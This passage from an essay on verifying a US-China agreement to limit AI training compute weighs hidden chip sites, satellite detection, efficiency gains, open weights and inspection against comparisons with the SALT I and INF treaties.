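The scheme would catch a company that used a declared data centre for a forbidden run, if the checks inside the building worked. It would also make it hard to divert large numbers of new chips. Its weakest point is undeclared chips, such as those a government had hidden before it signed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach the same conclusion about all proposals of this kind. They cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked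 only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still think that roughly a million chips might be unaccounted for.

A hidden site matters more the faster it could break the limit. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what an observer would see, alongside a rough calculation of the time needed. The calculation assumes that an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Some other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

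| H100s at the site | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look odd on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

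Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in the sample above ten megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings. A state that disguised its data centres might hide 10,000 chips or more.

MIRI's limit would therefore be very hard to enforce against a government with hidden chips, because a site barely small enough to escape detection could break it in a few days. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check. Breaking it would take about 100,000 H100s most of a year, which would give spies and satellites time to find the site and disgruntled employees time to report it. But a ban that high would have allowed every publicly known model in 2025, so it would do nothing about the dangers those models already posed.

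Small sites could also work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which splits one training run among many sites, could make even clusters that inspectors had dismissed as too small useful. A hundred hidden sites of 1,000 chips each might do the work of one site of 100,000, though less efficiently.

### How efficiency and open weights erode the scheme

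Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number required falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100s, which the scheme lets anyone keep without inspection, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train a model as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI scheme, cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold improvement each year. With a sixtyfold improvement, training time would fall by about as much in roughly one year.

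This is why the scheme restricts research as well as chips, though research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors who watch declared chips cannot rule out discoveries made in small, secret data centres. MIRI's researchers hope that interviews will help, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. But interviews would help less once AI systems can do much of the research, because a government could then run a secret programme with very few staff.

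Missile agreements did not have this problem. A silo built in 1972 was as easy to count in 1980, and engineers could not shrink it to a third of its size every year. An AI agreement would need new limits every year or so to stay as strict as when the two governments signed it.

Published weights also undermine the scheme, which lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues assumed, in November 2025, that none was catastrophically dangerous. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model is on thousands of private computers, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

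In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Now that the weights are public, no treaty could recall them, whether or not the model's hacking ability makes it catastrophically dangerous.

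### Inspection and secrets

Checks strong enough to reveal cheating can also reveal what a government or company has good reason to keep secret. An inspector who reads a company's training code to make sure a run is legal could take its best ideas back to their own country. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, so they are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

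The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty let inspectors check one thing while revealing little else. Engineers are looking for something similar for AI. One approach is to keep a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors could later rerun part of the work on a small, jointly guarded computer and check whether the results match the fingerprints.

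The two governments would also have to agree on who makes the equipment. Beijing would suspect an American device in a Chinese data centre of spying, and Washington would suspect a Chinese one of giving false readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a design meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. China's internet regulator showed this kind of suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. American legislators had recently proposed location checks for exported chips. Washington wanted the checks to stop smuggling, but treaty inspectors would need something very similar.

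China is more open than the Soviet Union was, except about its armed forces. The Soviet Union first accepted compulsory inspections on its own soil in 1986, under Gorbachev. China has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since 1997, and its AI companies publish detailed papers and entire models. An American laboratory can examine a downloaded Chinese model far more thoroughly than a Chinese laboratory can examine GPT-6 or Claude. But China has never declared how many nuclear warheads it has, and it would be at least as reluctant to open a military data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests that satellites alone could now count silos, bombers and submarines in port, and that such an arrangement might appeal to China. Satellites could also count large data centres, but they couldn't show what the chips inside were doing.

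The United States has also been reluctant to accept inspections. In 1987 it proposed that INF inspectors should be able to go almost anywhere at short notice. When Moscow showed that it might agree, American officials thought about Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants and withdrew the idea. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had badly violated, because it feared exposing its biodefence work and its drug companies' commercial secrets. AI companies would have stronger grounds for the same objection, because anyone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product.

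### Who can bind the companies

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, so when the Soviet Union broke a treaty, its leaders had decided to do so. With AI, a company might break an agreement that its government was keeping, and the other country would have to guess whether that government had known.

In 2026 Washington showed that it can act quickly against a company when it wants to. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The weakened order on reviewing new models that Trump signed that month created a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in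 Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These powers would be useful for an agreement on releasing models, but much less so for one on building them. The government was able to withdraw models that Anthropic had already trained because customers use them through Anthropic's servers. Nobody could have withdrawn a model that people had downloaded. A cap on training would probably need a law from Congress, and companies would lobby and sue to stop it. Chinese officials also can't see how the present arrangement works, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

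China has more formal control. Its 2023 rules on chatbots require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering one to the Chinese public. The state can also push companies to give up things they badly want, as when it kept them from importing American chips. But the registration rules cover public services in China and largely exempt training and internal use. They also have not stopped companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Beijing could probably stop this, but it has encouraged open publication instead.

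Dodge and Hochberg expect a treaty to bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The evidence better fits a division between releasing models and training them. Either government could probably stop a company from releasing a model, but neither has yet shown that it can limit what a company trains. Dodge and Hochberg's worry is more convincing for secret state-run projects. China has fewer independent courts and journalists to expose one, although American agencies have also hidden large programmes for years. A government's control over its companies gives no protection if the government itself means to cheat, so the other side would still need its own satellites, spies and inspectors.

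### What present methods could check

| Agreement | Prospects with present methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List every data centre above about ten megawatts | Good, using satellites and power records | A state could disguise a few sites |
| Do not publish the weights of certain models | Good, because publication is public | Theft and private copying |
| Test models before public release | Fair, because the rival can test them afterwards | Models that stay inside a company or army |
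| Ban training above 10²⁷ operations | Fair, if inspectors can enter declared sites | Unproven monitoring tools and linked small sites |
| Ban training above 10²⁴ operations | Poor | A hidden site could break the ban in days |
| Stop research into efficient training | Poor | Small teams, and AI that does research |
| Delete a dangerous model | None | Nobody can prove that no copy exists |
| Keep people in charge of military decisions | Almost none | The software sits inside secret systems |

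The agreements with good prospects resemble SALT I because they cover things an outsider can see. They would also share its faults, since a list of data centres would not limit what the chips do, just as a count of silos did not limit warheads. The ban at 10²⁷ is closer to the INF Treaty because checking compliance requires inspectors inside the other country's buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but it also cites a finding that the strictest audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

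American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile fields for about a decade before the superpowers signed SALT I, so both governments knew what they could count. The United States and China have no such experience with data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining some through chip exports, where American officials already need to know that chips have stayed with the approved buyer. The methods range from audits of the seller's records to video tours and in-person visits. If Beijing allowed such checks in return for a steadier supply of chips, both governments would learn which ones worked before relying on them for anything more important.
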